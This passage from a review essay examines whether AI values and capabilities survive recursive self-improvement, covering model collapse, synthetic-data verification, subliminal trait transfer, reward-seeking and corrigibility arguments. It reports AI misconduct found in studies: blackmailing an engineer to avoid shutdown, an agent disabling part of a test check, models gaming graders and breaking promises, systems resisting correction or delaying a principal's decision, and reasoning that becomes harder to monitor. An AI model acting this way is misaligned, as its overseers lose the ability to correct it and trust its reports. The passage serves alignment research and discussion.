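Each round multiplies the gap between the model and the truth by 1 − αₜ, where αₜ is the outside share in round t. Zenil and colleagues reject as too strong the claim that the model must stop improving if the outside share fades to nothing. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the remaining gap is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, and it shrinks towards zero. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the gap falls to 3/4, then 2/3, then 5/8 of its original size, but never below half. As long as no single share is 100%, the gap closes completely only if the shares add up to infinity.

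Turgeman and Tirer's result is consistent with this, even though a 1/t share of real data in round t's batch is too small in their setting. Each new batch there joins a growing pool and makes up only about 1/t of it, so the batch's real data amount to about 1/t² of the pool, which fails Zenil's test too. A share that shrinks much more slowly, such as 1/ln(t + 2), is large enough in both settings.

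Zenil's formula assumes that the model reproduces the mixture exactly. With finite samples, a sufficient condition is that the number of outside examples per round also grows without limit, which a loop that takes in 1,000 human documents a year does not meet. The formula also assumes that the truth stays the same. Language and facts change, and once the outside share has shrunk almost to zero, it may be too small to keep the model up to date.

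The share of human text in the training data can understate how much outside signal a model receives. Zenil and colleagues also count proof checkers, experiments and the rules of games such as Go. These help a model improve at a task, but they can't restore a dialect that has dropped out of its training data.

### Old outputs among the new examples

All these results concern averages over random samples. In *Language Generation with Replay*, Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) instead ask whether a learner can still succeed in the worst case if its own outputs return as training examples. In their game, an adversary secretly picks a language, meaning an infinite set of valid strings, from a known collection. In each round, the adversary shows the learner a string from the language, and the learner outputs a string of its own. The learner wins if, from some point on, every string it outputs is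 valid and new. In the replay version, the adversary may also show any of the learner's earlier outputs, including invalid ones.

The learner could protect itself by ignoring every string that it has already output. But some of those strings are valid, and when the adversary shows them as real examples, the learner loses the information. Whether this matters depends on what counts as winning:

- If the learner has to succeed after a fixed number of different examples, whatever the language, replay makes no difference.
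- If the number may depend on the language but not on the order of the examples, replay makes some winnable games unwinnable.
- If the learner only has to succeed eventually, replay does no harm when the collection is countable, meaning that its languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. It can do harm in larger collections.
- If the learner has to name a whole language that contains only valid strings, replay can defeat it even when the collection is finite.

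Racca and colleagues compare the successful strategies to data cleaning, watermarking and output filtering. Training on web text is easier than their game because nobody chooses the examples to mislead the model. But their learner has unlimited computing power and can recognise every string it ever produced, while a developer has to deal with paraphrases and with text from other companies' models. Winning the game also requires valid new strings but not variety, so a learner that wrote only about cats could win. A positive result is therefore weak evidence that a model will preserve the range of its original data.

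### Checking synthetic data before training on it

Developers who can't tell real text from synthetic text may still be able to check whether it is correct. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, analyse this kind of checking in linear regression. A model learns from real examples, then generates answers to new questions with some random noise added. A verifier accepts an answer only if it is within a set distance of the true value, and the model trains on the accepted answers.

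Suppose a model estimates a flat's rent at £1,000 when the true figure is £1,100. With noise, its answers range from perhaps £850 to £1,150. If the verifier accepts only answers within £50 of the truth, every accepted answer is at least £1,050, and training on them raises the estimate. Some noise is necessary because if every answer were close to £1,000, the verifier would reject them all.

When training updated only some of the model's weights, as developers often do to save computing, making the verifier stricter reduced the error at first but then increased it because fewer answers passed. Each round reduced the influence of the original error by at least a constant factor when training updated all the weights and the check was strict enough relative to the noise. With verification, repeated training on synthetic data can therefore improve a model even without new real examples.

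The theory's main assumption is that the verifier measures every error exactly. Maths problems with an answer key come close to this, but most writing has no answer key. The theory also models regression, where each question has only one true answer, so it can't show whether variety among correct answers is lost. In the hospital example, the checker made the leaflets more complete while the question-and-answer format almost vanished. To protect the original proportions, developers would have to check the whole collection as well as each item, for example by comparing how often each format or dialect appears in the original and generated data.

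### Collapse through retrieval

A system can lose variety in a similar way without any training. Many chatbots search the web and base their answers on the pages they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If people publish articles based on a chatbot's answers, the chatbot may later find those articles and use them as sources.

*RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) simulated this with GPT, Gemini and Claude models and 1,019 questions, such as who the best Twitch streamers are. In each round, a model answered a question ten times using a set of web pages, then expanded one or more of its answers into online articles. These articles replaced some or all of the original pages or joined them in a searchable pool. In 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6%), the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time.

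In the Twitch example, one streamer appeared in two of the ten original answers and another in five. After five rounds of replacing one page at a time, every streamer appeared in all ten answers or in none. Repeating the simulation left different streamers in the answers, as expected if chance differences in the early rounds decided the outcome. Besides sampling, another cause was that the model cited its own articles more often than the original pages, even after the researchers controlled for quality. A single article by the model could therefore trigger the collapse. When the researchers added no such articles, the answers did not collapse.

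The simulations leave out the new pages that people would keep publishing, and two of the three designs guarantee that the model sees its own articles. Both choices make collapse more likely than on the real web. The questions also have no single right answer, whereas for a factual question, agreement among all ten answers would be good. The damage should be easier to reverse than in a retrained model, since the weights have not changed. Removing the model's articles from the search results would let it draw on the original pages again, if they are still online.

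## Whether values and instructions survive repeated self-improvement

A developer can tell whether a model has lost a dialect by counting how often the dialect appears in its output. Loss of intended values is harder to detect, because values matter most when they conflict with something else, such as finishing a task. A model may still decline obviously harmful requests and describe its guidelines correctly after it has begun to break them in untested situations.

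The most direct experiment would have a model build its successor, compare how the two behave in situations that test the intended values, and repeat this for several generations. Such experiments are rare, and most studies use an easier substitute, such as later drafts by an unchanged model, an agent that saves notes between tasks, a student model that learns from a teacher's text, or later checkpoints of a single training run.

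### Training against written principles

Developers can try to hold values steady by writing them down and having the model compare its work with the text. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described an early version of this in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They took a model trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm and gave it requests designed to provoke harmful answers. The model criticised each answer using a principle from a list of 16, rewrote it, and repeated this up to four times. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compared pairs of new answers and chose the one that fitted the principles better, and the researchers used those choices to produce a reward for reinforcement learning.

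Human raters found the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human feedback about harm, and it was also less evasive. But with too much reinforcement learning, it could become overly harsh and add the same reassuring phrases to most of its answers to harmful requests.

The principles give every round of the loop the same reference, but the model still has to interpret them. It may therefore misjudge harm in the same way when it writes, criticises and compares answers.

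Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, a much longer document, describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models. Anthropic uses it in training and treats it as the final authority on its vision for Claude, but warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match that vision.

### What carried over to new situations

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tests whether training based on this document changes behaviour in situations unlike the training examples. Its main tests put the model in fictional scenarios where it could reach a goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 used those means after training on different data, averaged over three such tests.

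| Additional training data | Tokens | Unethical actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI declining similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI reasoning about its values | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

The advice data worked about as well as the largest set of temptations and used one twenty-eighth as much text, even though in the advice conversations the person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote these conversations. Its last step was to reread each one alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrite its answer to fit. When the researchers skipped this step, the model they trained still behaved unethically 19% of the time.

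This is a working example of self-training on self-refined answers, with a written constitution as the reference. The model evidently wrote better answers when given the constitution than it did by default, and training made those better answers more common. The experiment ran the loop only once, so it didn't test whether further passes would add anything. The choice of evaluator also mattered. Selecting examples with the preference model used for ordinary training produced an even weaker result than the 15% one, probably because that model was poor at judging such situations.

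A lower score on the blackmail test did not always mean the model behaved better elsewhere. Training on close copies of the test scenarios barely improved results on a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such copies, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A self-improving loop that kept whichever version did best on the blackmail test could therefore have kept one that behaved worse in other situations.

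Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training targeted harmlessness and so encouraged similar behavior. The researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating.

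Anthropic has applied these techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the tests of unethical actions. These successors to Claude 4 behave better than it did on these tests, but people discovered the fault in Claude 4, worked out its likely cause and designed the new training. The improvement is therefore good evidence that developers can correct a line of models, but much weaker evidence that the models would correct themselves.

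The same examples of good behaviour can also teach models different values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had models read documents about a written specification before training them on examples. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which specification they had read about. A successor that learns only from its predecessor's good behaviour might therefore learn to behave that way for a different reason, and act differently in a new situation where the two reasons conflict.

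Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less hopeful than Kutasov and colleagues, reporting that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible if training can have broad effects but these depend heavily on the data. Kutasov and colleagues' own results contain signs of narrow effects. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and even Claude Opus 4.5 answered differently when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe. A model may not apply the values it associates with one character when it plays another.

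### When moral self-correction settles

Kutasov and colleagues' loop ran only once, so it can't show what happens when a model repeatedly revises an answer to improve its moral quality. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) studied this in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, using instructions that gave a general goal without pointing out any particular fault. Performance improved and then levelled off over several rounds. They propose that repeating the instruction activates moral concepts inside the model, which makes it less uncertain, and that the answers settle as those concepts stabilise.

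Once the loop converges, a developer can stop it without worrying that another round would have changed much. But the final answer can still be morally wrong, just as a converged answer in arithmetic can be incorrect. Suppose a letting agency's assistant drafts a reply to a would-be tenant and follows repeated instructions to make it fairer. After three rounds the text stops changing. The tone is now equally polite to everyone, but the reply still applies an income rule that excludes people who live on disability benefits, because the model never connected that rule with fairness.

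This kind of convergence also does not show that values persist without help, because a person or program repeats the moral instruction in every round. The weights stay the same throughout, so the result applies to successive drafts from one model rather than to successive models.

### A numerical index of drift

Sahoo and colleagues tried to put a number on drift. Their Goal Drift Index adds up four kinds of difference between a model's current output and its initial output, weighted by how well each helped to predict which answers people had labelled as drifting:

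index = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

The first term measures the difference in meaning between two answers. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers called an embedding and calculates the similarity s between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The term equals (1 − s)/2. The distribution term compares the embeddings of recent answers with those from the baseline. The structure term tracks features such as length and the use of lists, and the vocabulary term compares word frequencies.

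Comparing each answer with the first one, rather than the previous one, makes sense because small changes in every round may add up to a large change that round-to-round comparisons never flag.

Sahoo and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on 63 tasks in each of three areas for up to 20 cycles, and set the loop to stop if the index passed 0.44.

| Task | Quality at the start | Quality at the end | Average drift index |
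|---|---|---|---|
| Python programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 |
| Grade-school maths | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 |
| Truthful answers | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 |

The truthfulness tasks improved least and drifted most. They also accounted for all 170 violations of the researchers' rules for acceptable answers, and more than half of these were fabrications. Early cycles brought most of the improvement with little drift, so Sahoo and colleagues suggest stopping after five to seven cycles.

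The index measures change, whether good or bad, so a model that replaces a false answer with a true one counts as drifting. Large changes in meaning also add little to the index. If the new answer's embedding is unrelated to the old one's, the meaning term is 0.5 and adds only 0.19 to the index, less than half of the threshold.

The index also gives an excellent score to a loop that perfectly preserves bad values from the first version, as Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge.

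The paper predicts that a loop without its safeguards would drift more, but it offers no measured comparison, so it isn't clear how much the safeguards achieved. It also gives conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled within 20 cycles, 91.5% in one place and 27.5% in another. This matters because a loop that has not settled may drift further.

The experiment is weak evidence about successor systems because it tests later drafts written with outside feedback. Each new cycle begins with a prompt based on an evaluation of the last answer, including a comparison with a reference solution. A training loop could drift in ways this experiment would not reveal.

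### Agents that change their own memory, tools and code

Changes last longer when an agent saves them. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao and colleagues studied "misevolution", in which an agent's self-improvement takes an unintended, harmful direction. They looked at changes to the model's weights and to the agent's memory, tools and workflow. Agents became less safe after accumulating memories of past tasks, and they introduced security flaws when they created or reused tools. This happened even with top models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

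One example is a customer-service agent that learns to give too many refunds. Its memory contains past conversations and the ratings customers gave them. Refunds tend to earn high ratings, so the agent starts to offer them to customers who only wanted help. The agent may get better at earning high ratings, but the company wanted it to solve problems within a refund policy. Every entry in its memory may be accurate, so checking the entries for errors would not reveal the drift.

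An agent can also rewrite its harness, the software around the model, including its prompts and tools. Chen, Wang and Qu describe this as the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself, and point out that such changes can accumulate indefinitely. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps an archive of coding agents, selects one, has it modify its own code, and tests the result on programming problems. Over 80 rounds, its score on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate test, one version scored highly by disabling part of a check without fixing the fault the check was meant to detect.

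These agents are successors in the sense that each wrote the code of the next. The experiment shows that a line of agents can become much more capable while some of them learn to defeat their evaluator. It can't show whether values stored in a model's weights would survive self-improvement, because the underlying language model stayed frozen throughout.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

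A model can pass an unwanted trait to the next model through training text, even after every example that shows the trait has been removed. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering out anything other than numbers in the required format, they fine-tuned a student model on the sequences. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a teacher that had learned to behave badly could also make a student behave badly.

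The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, so the numbers probably don't contain a hidden message that any reader could decode. A made-up model with two weights shows how the transfer can work. Suppose the model's preference for owls is the sum of both weights, while the next number in a sequence depends only on the first. Both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises both to 1, so its preference is 2. The student's weights also start at 0, and learning to reproduce the teacher's numbers raises its first weight to 1. Its preference for owls is now 1, half the teacher's, though it was trained only on numbers. A model with a different internal layout might produce numbers using weights that don't affect its preference for owls.

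Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version for small training steps. Let Δ be the difference between the teacher's weights and the weights that both models started from. Let J describe how the outputs on the student's training inputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, with η setting the step size, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ. The agreement between this movement and the teacher's own change is:

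Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

Whatever the training inputs are about, the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, and usually points partly toward it. If the teacher acquired a trait through a small training step, the student tends to acquire some of it too. The proof doesn't determine how much of the trait transfers, and longer training could undo the effect.

In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied three traits in a version of Google's Gemini: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived scenario. After its initial training, this version had received only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example answers. They traced the date confusion and the blackmail largely to the teacher model that had written those answers. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the teacher's answers with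 a different teacher's removed both traits, but leaving the prompts out altogether did not.

This may be because the remaining examples still carried the traits, whereas answers from another teacher taught different behaviour. Engels and Nanda discuss subliminal learning as one of seven hypotheses for why filters fail, and don't yet know which examples or features of the data are responsible. Their study is closer to how companies build successors than the experiment with owls is, because it examines a major company's model and traits that nobody deliberately introduced.

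Inheritance can also preserve good traits. Engels and Nanda point out that a behaviour becomes easier to pass on once developers have taught it to a teacher model, for example through reinforcement learning. But a loop that copies its teacher well may also preserve the teacher's flaws, so the choice of teacher matters as much as the quality of each example. Kutasov and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to write their training conversations because the more capable Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour they wanted to remove.

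### Growing sensitivity to the grader

Values can also change because of what training rewards. Reinforcement learning uses a grader, an automatic process that scores the model's attempts. A model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to work out what the grader scores highly and do that. As long as the two match, both models behave the same way and earn the same reward, so training can't correct the second model.

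Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish them. They trained two copies of a version of OpenAI's o3 on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. A model that doesn't care about the grader should not break the promise more often when it expects the grader to reward finishing the task.

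The researchers repeated the test on an early and a late checkpoint of the same training run. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint could look very honest or very dishonest, depending on what it had learned about the grader. Developers who tested only the copy that expected a reward for honesty might have concluded that its honesty had improved during training, since its rate of broken promises was 9%, compared with 24% earlier.

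The effect also appeared in choices with no moral content, such as which style of quotation marks to use in code. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints more often followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users or developers. When the documents gave conflicting preferences for two other authorities, the results changed comparatively little during training, so the later model had not simply become generally more suggestible.

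Learning to cheat had a similar effect on another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b. The unmodified model's behaviour shifted toward the grader's supposed preference by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with an average of 86 points in versions that others had trained to cheat on tests.

These checkpoints come from a large training run, so they are better evidence about growing capability than later drafts by a frozen model. But they are stages of one model, and earlier stages did not design later ones. The run also had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the version of o3 that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues found that the strength of the trend varied between tests, and that some models recognised such a set-up as a test and chose what they thought the evaluators wanted to see.

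Reinforcement learning may not always make models more sensitive to their graders. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, on a different model with different training, so it doesn't refute the o3 result.

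### Why some traits spread during training

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The basic idea of selection is visible in a much simpler model. Suppose a share q of a model's attempts show some trait. Those attempts earn an average reward of r₁, and the others earn r₀. If a single adjustable number controls how often the trait appears, the push toward the trait is proportional to:

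q(1 − q)(r₁ − r₀)

A trait spreads if it raises the reward, whether or not anyone wanted it. It spreads slowly while it is very rare, because few attempts have it and can be rewarded for it.

Suppose a model trains equally on ten kinds of task. One trick adds 0.3 to the reward but works on only one kind of task. Working out what the grader rewards adds 0.1 on all ten. If the model trained only on the kind where the trick works, the trick would have the larger advantage. Averaged over all ten kinds, the trick adds only 0.03, while studying the grader still adds 0.1. Apollo Research's framework likewise predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

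If many graders share a flaw, such as rewarding answers that only look complete, training on more varied tasks can help a model learn to exploit that flaw everywhere. Kutasov and colleagues found that more varied safety training made good behaviour carry over better, but their rewards favoured the behaviour they wanted, so good behaviour was a strategy that worked across tasks. Adding more tasks is therefore a poor remedy unless some of them reward the intended behaviour when the usual graders would not.

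### Checking a later model with an earlier one's tools

Developers may be able to detect such changes by monitoring the model's internal activity. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Guannan Qu (2026) built a monitor from the internal activity of an early checkpoint of a coding model, without using any model-generated examples of cheating. After reinforcement learning made a later checkpoint cheat more, the unchanged monitor detected the cheating and located it in the text. Qu also used these internal measurements to steer the model away from cheating while keeping its honest solutions.

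This is encouraging for versions that share most of their weights. A successor with entirely new weights would represent information differently internally, so developers would probably have to build a new monitor and check that it detects the same things. Qu also used the monitor to guide training, with good results, but a model trained this way could learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

Recent evidence from actual successors suggests that developers will need such tools. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In both cases, developers may learn less about why the newer model acted as it did from reading its reasoning, even if its values have not changed.

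AI systems can also help repair the values of other models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. The best methods worked on tests the agents had not used in their search, and on models up to 4.7 times as large as the one the agents had practised on. These methods did better than those from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

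The agents here were improving other models rather than passing their own values on to a successor. They could also measure progress on public benchmarks that people had already built for these kinds of misbehaviour. If no such benchmark existed for a value, an agent trying to preserve it would have to judge its own success, and if it misunderstood the value, the mistake could pass unnoticed into the next model.

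## The argument that a faithful system will keep its successors faithful

A model that shared its designers' values would have a reason to catch mistakes that gave its successor different values, because such a successor would work against its aims. Developers might then need to get only one generation right, because each generation would check the next. This is the most promising argument for recursive assurance, since it explains how repetition could help instead of assuming that it does.

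### Why a system might protect its goals

In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) asked whether self-improving systems would still behave as intended after many generations, and named self-preservation as one of their four natural drives. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* explains that this drive covers a system's goals as well as its existence, because a system with altered goals would probably pursue different ends, which is a bad outcome by its current goals. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) defines a drive as a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it.

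Suppose a system has the goal of planting trees and can build one of two successors. The first would plant a million trees. The second is more capable but has the goal of mowing lawns, so it would mow a billion and plant no trees. The current system compares them only by how many trees they would plant, so it builds the first.

To compare successors in this way, a system has to know its goals. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a text on Omohundro's website, adds that a system needs a precise model of its own design to redesign itself completely, especially of its utility function, the rule that scores possible outcomes. A neural network has no such rule written out for it to copy.

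The argument also applies to bad goals. If the tree-planting system learned from examples that mostly showed pines, its goal may be to plant pines, even though its designers wanted mixed woodland. It would then have the same reason to pass the mistake on, and to resist anyone who tried to correct it. This is why safety researchers usually treat goal preservation as a danger.

### Corrigibility as a basin of attraction

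The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed aiming for corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction. In a passage quoted in Wei Dai's *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, he accepts that an agent with a distorted version of its overseer's preferences would normally pass on the distortion, but says that a corrigible agent prefers successors that share the overseer's actual preferences. The agent may have only a rough idea of those preferences, but it knows that the overseer would want it to understand them better. The corrigible version of the tree-planting system would build a successor better at finding out what its owners want, and that successor would discover that they also wanted oaks.

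If this is right, many slightly wrong starting points lead to the same place, as balls released at different points inside a bowl all roll to the bottom. Christiano calls the set of such starting points a basin of attraction. The argument contains two claims: that a corrigible system will stay corrigible, and that a nearly corrigible system will become more so. The second is harder to defend, because the flaw may be in the system's willingness to accept correction.

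Similar reasoning supports proposals to hand AI safety research over to AI systems. Once thousands of fast agents are doing the research, people can't check most of it and their approval becomes a formality. The first agents don't have to be perfect under these proposals, only at least as capable and trustworthy as the researchers they replace. The argument then proceeds by induction:

- The first agents behave safely in tests that resemble the work, and they are not faking good behaviour to pass.
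- Behaving safely includes trying to stay safe, so the agents question one another, examine one another's internal activity and make the tests harder as the work gets harder.
- Different agents tend to go wrong in different circumstances, so the others can notice when one does.
- If the agents maintain their safety at one stage as well as people would have, they begin the next stage able to do so again.

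The conclusion is only that the agents will do as well as people would have done, which may not be good enough.

Some forum posts go further and propose "recursive closure", in which a system checks its own reasoning for contradictions at every level. Misaligned states supposedly collapse while coherent ones survive. This is the purest form of recursive assurance, since it uses no outside reference. But coherence doesn't guarantee good values, since a plan to embezzle money can also be coherent.

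Put together, these arguments rely on four premises:

1. The first system is close enough to what its designers intended.
2. It acts to make its successors faithful to that intention.
3. It can tell whether a proposed successor is faithful.
4. Each generation removes more error than it adds.

The second and third premises have to hold for each new generation. If there is a 99% chance that they do in each generation, and a single failure is permanent, the chance of getting through 50 generations without a failure is about 61%.

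### Whether the first system is close enough

Developers judge a system mainly by its behaviour, but systems with different goals can behave identically in training. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which a system earned rewards for opening chests and needed one key for each. There were always more chests than keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests. It collected all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. It had apparently learned to value the keys themselves, which its behaviour in training could not have revealed.

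*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (Gillen, 2025) compares the developers' position to that of engineers who can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake. The ship will have to survive a storm in mid-ocean after ten years of wear. Lake tests will reveal leaks and poor handling, which the engineers can fix. To prepare for the storm, they need theory to predict how much stress large waves cause and how quickly parts corrode. For an AI system, the lake corresponds to a laboratory where the system has little control and has not yet thought about improving itself. The storm represents the conditions it faces after it has run ten large research projects, redesigned itself and reconsidered why it does what it does.

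Gillen argues that testing and fixing will "run out of fuel" before reaching the most important flaws, because the process needs problems that people can see, understand and repair. Once the system passes every available test, the remaining flaws are those that only new conditions would expose, and developers have no theory that predicts them. Some repairs may also hide a flaw by teaching the system to pass the test, much as training on close copies of the blackmail scenarios barely improved Claude's behaviour elsewhere.

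The natural reply is that developers can take the ship out to sea gradually, by testing and retraining the system as it gains abilities and freedom. Gillen accepts that each extra test and repair improves the odds a little but expects the benefit to level off quickly, because a system as capable as a human researcher may recognise a test and adjust its behaviour. Gillen considers this route "near guaranteed to fail", an estimate based on imagining flaws that could pass every test and judging how plausible they are. Gillen acknowledges that this exercise can exaggerate the risk because it rewards creativity in finding unlikely flaws. The ship comparison is a good reason not to infer closeness from test results alone, but it doesn't establish how probable failure is.

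The meaning of "close" is also unclear. Max Harms had proposed building a system whose only ultimate goal is to empower the people in charge of it without manipulating them, and expected an almost corrigible system to help them correct it. Gillen reports some success in explaining the problem to Harms, who has since revised the proposal. A neural network might behave almost perfectly and still need a completely different design to become reliably corrigible, although the picture of a basin suggests that a small change would be enough. Similarly, a stopped clock and a slow clock can both be one minute wrong, but the stopped one needs a new mechanism rather than a small adjustment. A redesign that large could take the network out of the basin.

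Dai worries instead that the overseer's own values may be distorted. People may give too much weight to a current ideology, avoid arguments against their beliefs, or make careless decisions about technologies that change their minds. A corrigible AI would then help them pursue the wrong things. Expecting a good outcome requires assuming a second basin, around human values, that draws people and their AI toward better values over time. But if that basin exists, it should also help systems that learn human values directly, and corrigibility loses much of its advantage over them.

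One commenter replied that corrigibility at least avoids permanently fixing today's best guess about values. Dai was not convinced, because an overseer who dislikes being challenged could still lock in bad values through a perfectly obedient system. Another commenter suggested that the basin may be wide in some directions and narrow in others, since good general habits of reasoning can correct themselves more easily than mistaken views on particular questions. Dai's objection shows that perfect fidelity to the designers' intentions could preserve a serious mistake, not that successors would lack that fidelity.

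### Whether it will act to keep its successors faithful

Goal preservation and corrigibility give different reasons to expect a system to care about its successors, and both can fail. A system can try to keep its goals stable and still change them as it learns. Suppose an assistant has the goal of helping the director of a charity. As it learns how much she cares about the charity's clients, it starts to care about them too. When she later decides to close a service for lack of money, the assistant delays the paperwork to protect the clients. It never set out to become less corrigible, and its new goals give it no reason to undo the change.

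Corrigibility can also weaken as a system becomes more confident. Suppose a system accepts correction only because it is unsure what people want. After years of observation, it believes the odds are a million to one in favour of people approving of a certain successor. If someone then objects, and an objection is a thousand times as likely when the system is wrong as when it is right, the odds still favour going ahead by a thousand to one. Gillen thinks real corrigibility has to survive such confidence, including when the designers made mistakes in specifying the goal.

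In the comments on Gillen's essay, one reader argued that this worry is overstated because a good reasoner never stops responding to evidence, so strong enough protests would make it reconsider. That is mathematically correct, but the protests have to provide more evidence as the system's confidence grows, and a second objection from the same person for the same reason adds little. The system also has to be able to consider the right explanation for the protests. If it can't represent the possibility that its whole understanding of the goal is wrong, it may conclude that the protesters are confused.

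Salib questions whether a capable system would choose to build a successor at all. On this view, a system has reason to "fear" a more capable successor, just as people have reason to fear advanced AI, because in both cases it is difficult to give the new system the intended goals. (Salib notes that readers can take such words as metaphors for how a system acts.)

In one of Salib's examples, designers reward a system for making paper clips, but it comes to value bending metal. It then trains a successor using the same reward. The successor finds that casting paper clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. It serves the designers' aim better because it makes more paper clips, but it fails by the original system's standards. A system that protected its own goals would therefore block a successor that was more faithful to the designers.

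How a system responds to this problem depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: recognising the risk, improving itself, and aligning a successor with its own goals. Salib thinks they will probably arrive in that order, because each seems harder than the one before. A system with only the first two would prefer to delay improving itself. Such a system would care what its successor values, which partly supports the argument for faithful successors, but it would delay because it couldn't yet control those values.

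Competition might push systems to build successors anyway. Salib, citing work in algorithmic game theory, expects AI systems to cooperate and avoid such a race more easily than people would. A more immediate difficulty is that companies currently decide when to build the next model. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, while people still set the direction of the work. If a company told a corrigible model to help train a successor it couldn't verify, the model could object but would have to let the company decide. A model that refused would be giving up some of its corrigibility to protect its successors' values.

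### Whether it can recognise a faithful successor

Even a system that cares about its successor's values may be unable to check them. Language models often miss errors in their own work, and in the owl experiment a preference passed from one model to another through lists of numbers. Salib argues that a trained model's goals are spread across billions of weights that nobody can yet fully interpret. A model that copies the reward its designers used still can't look up the goals it actually learned and install them in a successor.

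Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents in its chatbot service and reported that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of them before release. Engineers had missed these bugs, so the review would have been a useful addition to human checking. But bugs that cause incidents are eventually noticed, while a small change in values might have no visible effect until a successor has much more freedom to act.

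A corrigible system could warn developers about such changes, but Gillen argues that for the most important ones it would have to guess, as a human researcher would, how a future system will behave in conditions that system has not yet met. A commenter asked whether there might be a middle stage in which the system has begun to meet new conditions, notices problems and would still report them. Gillen agreed that this could happen when the change is gradual, but expected many changes to happen quickly once the system turned its attention to them.

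The commenter noted that people often lose a religious faith in stages, with small doubts long before the final break. Gillen accepted the comparison and added that developers would be like a pastor who tries to catch each doubt in time. The comparison suggests a possible test of the premise. If models' goals tend to change gradually and the models report the early signs, the premise becomes much more plausible. It would fail if the first clear sign came after a model had stopped wanting to report it.

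### Proof as a standard of trust

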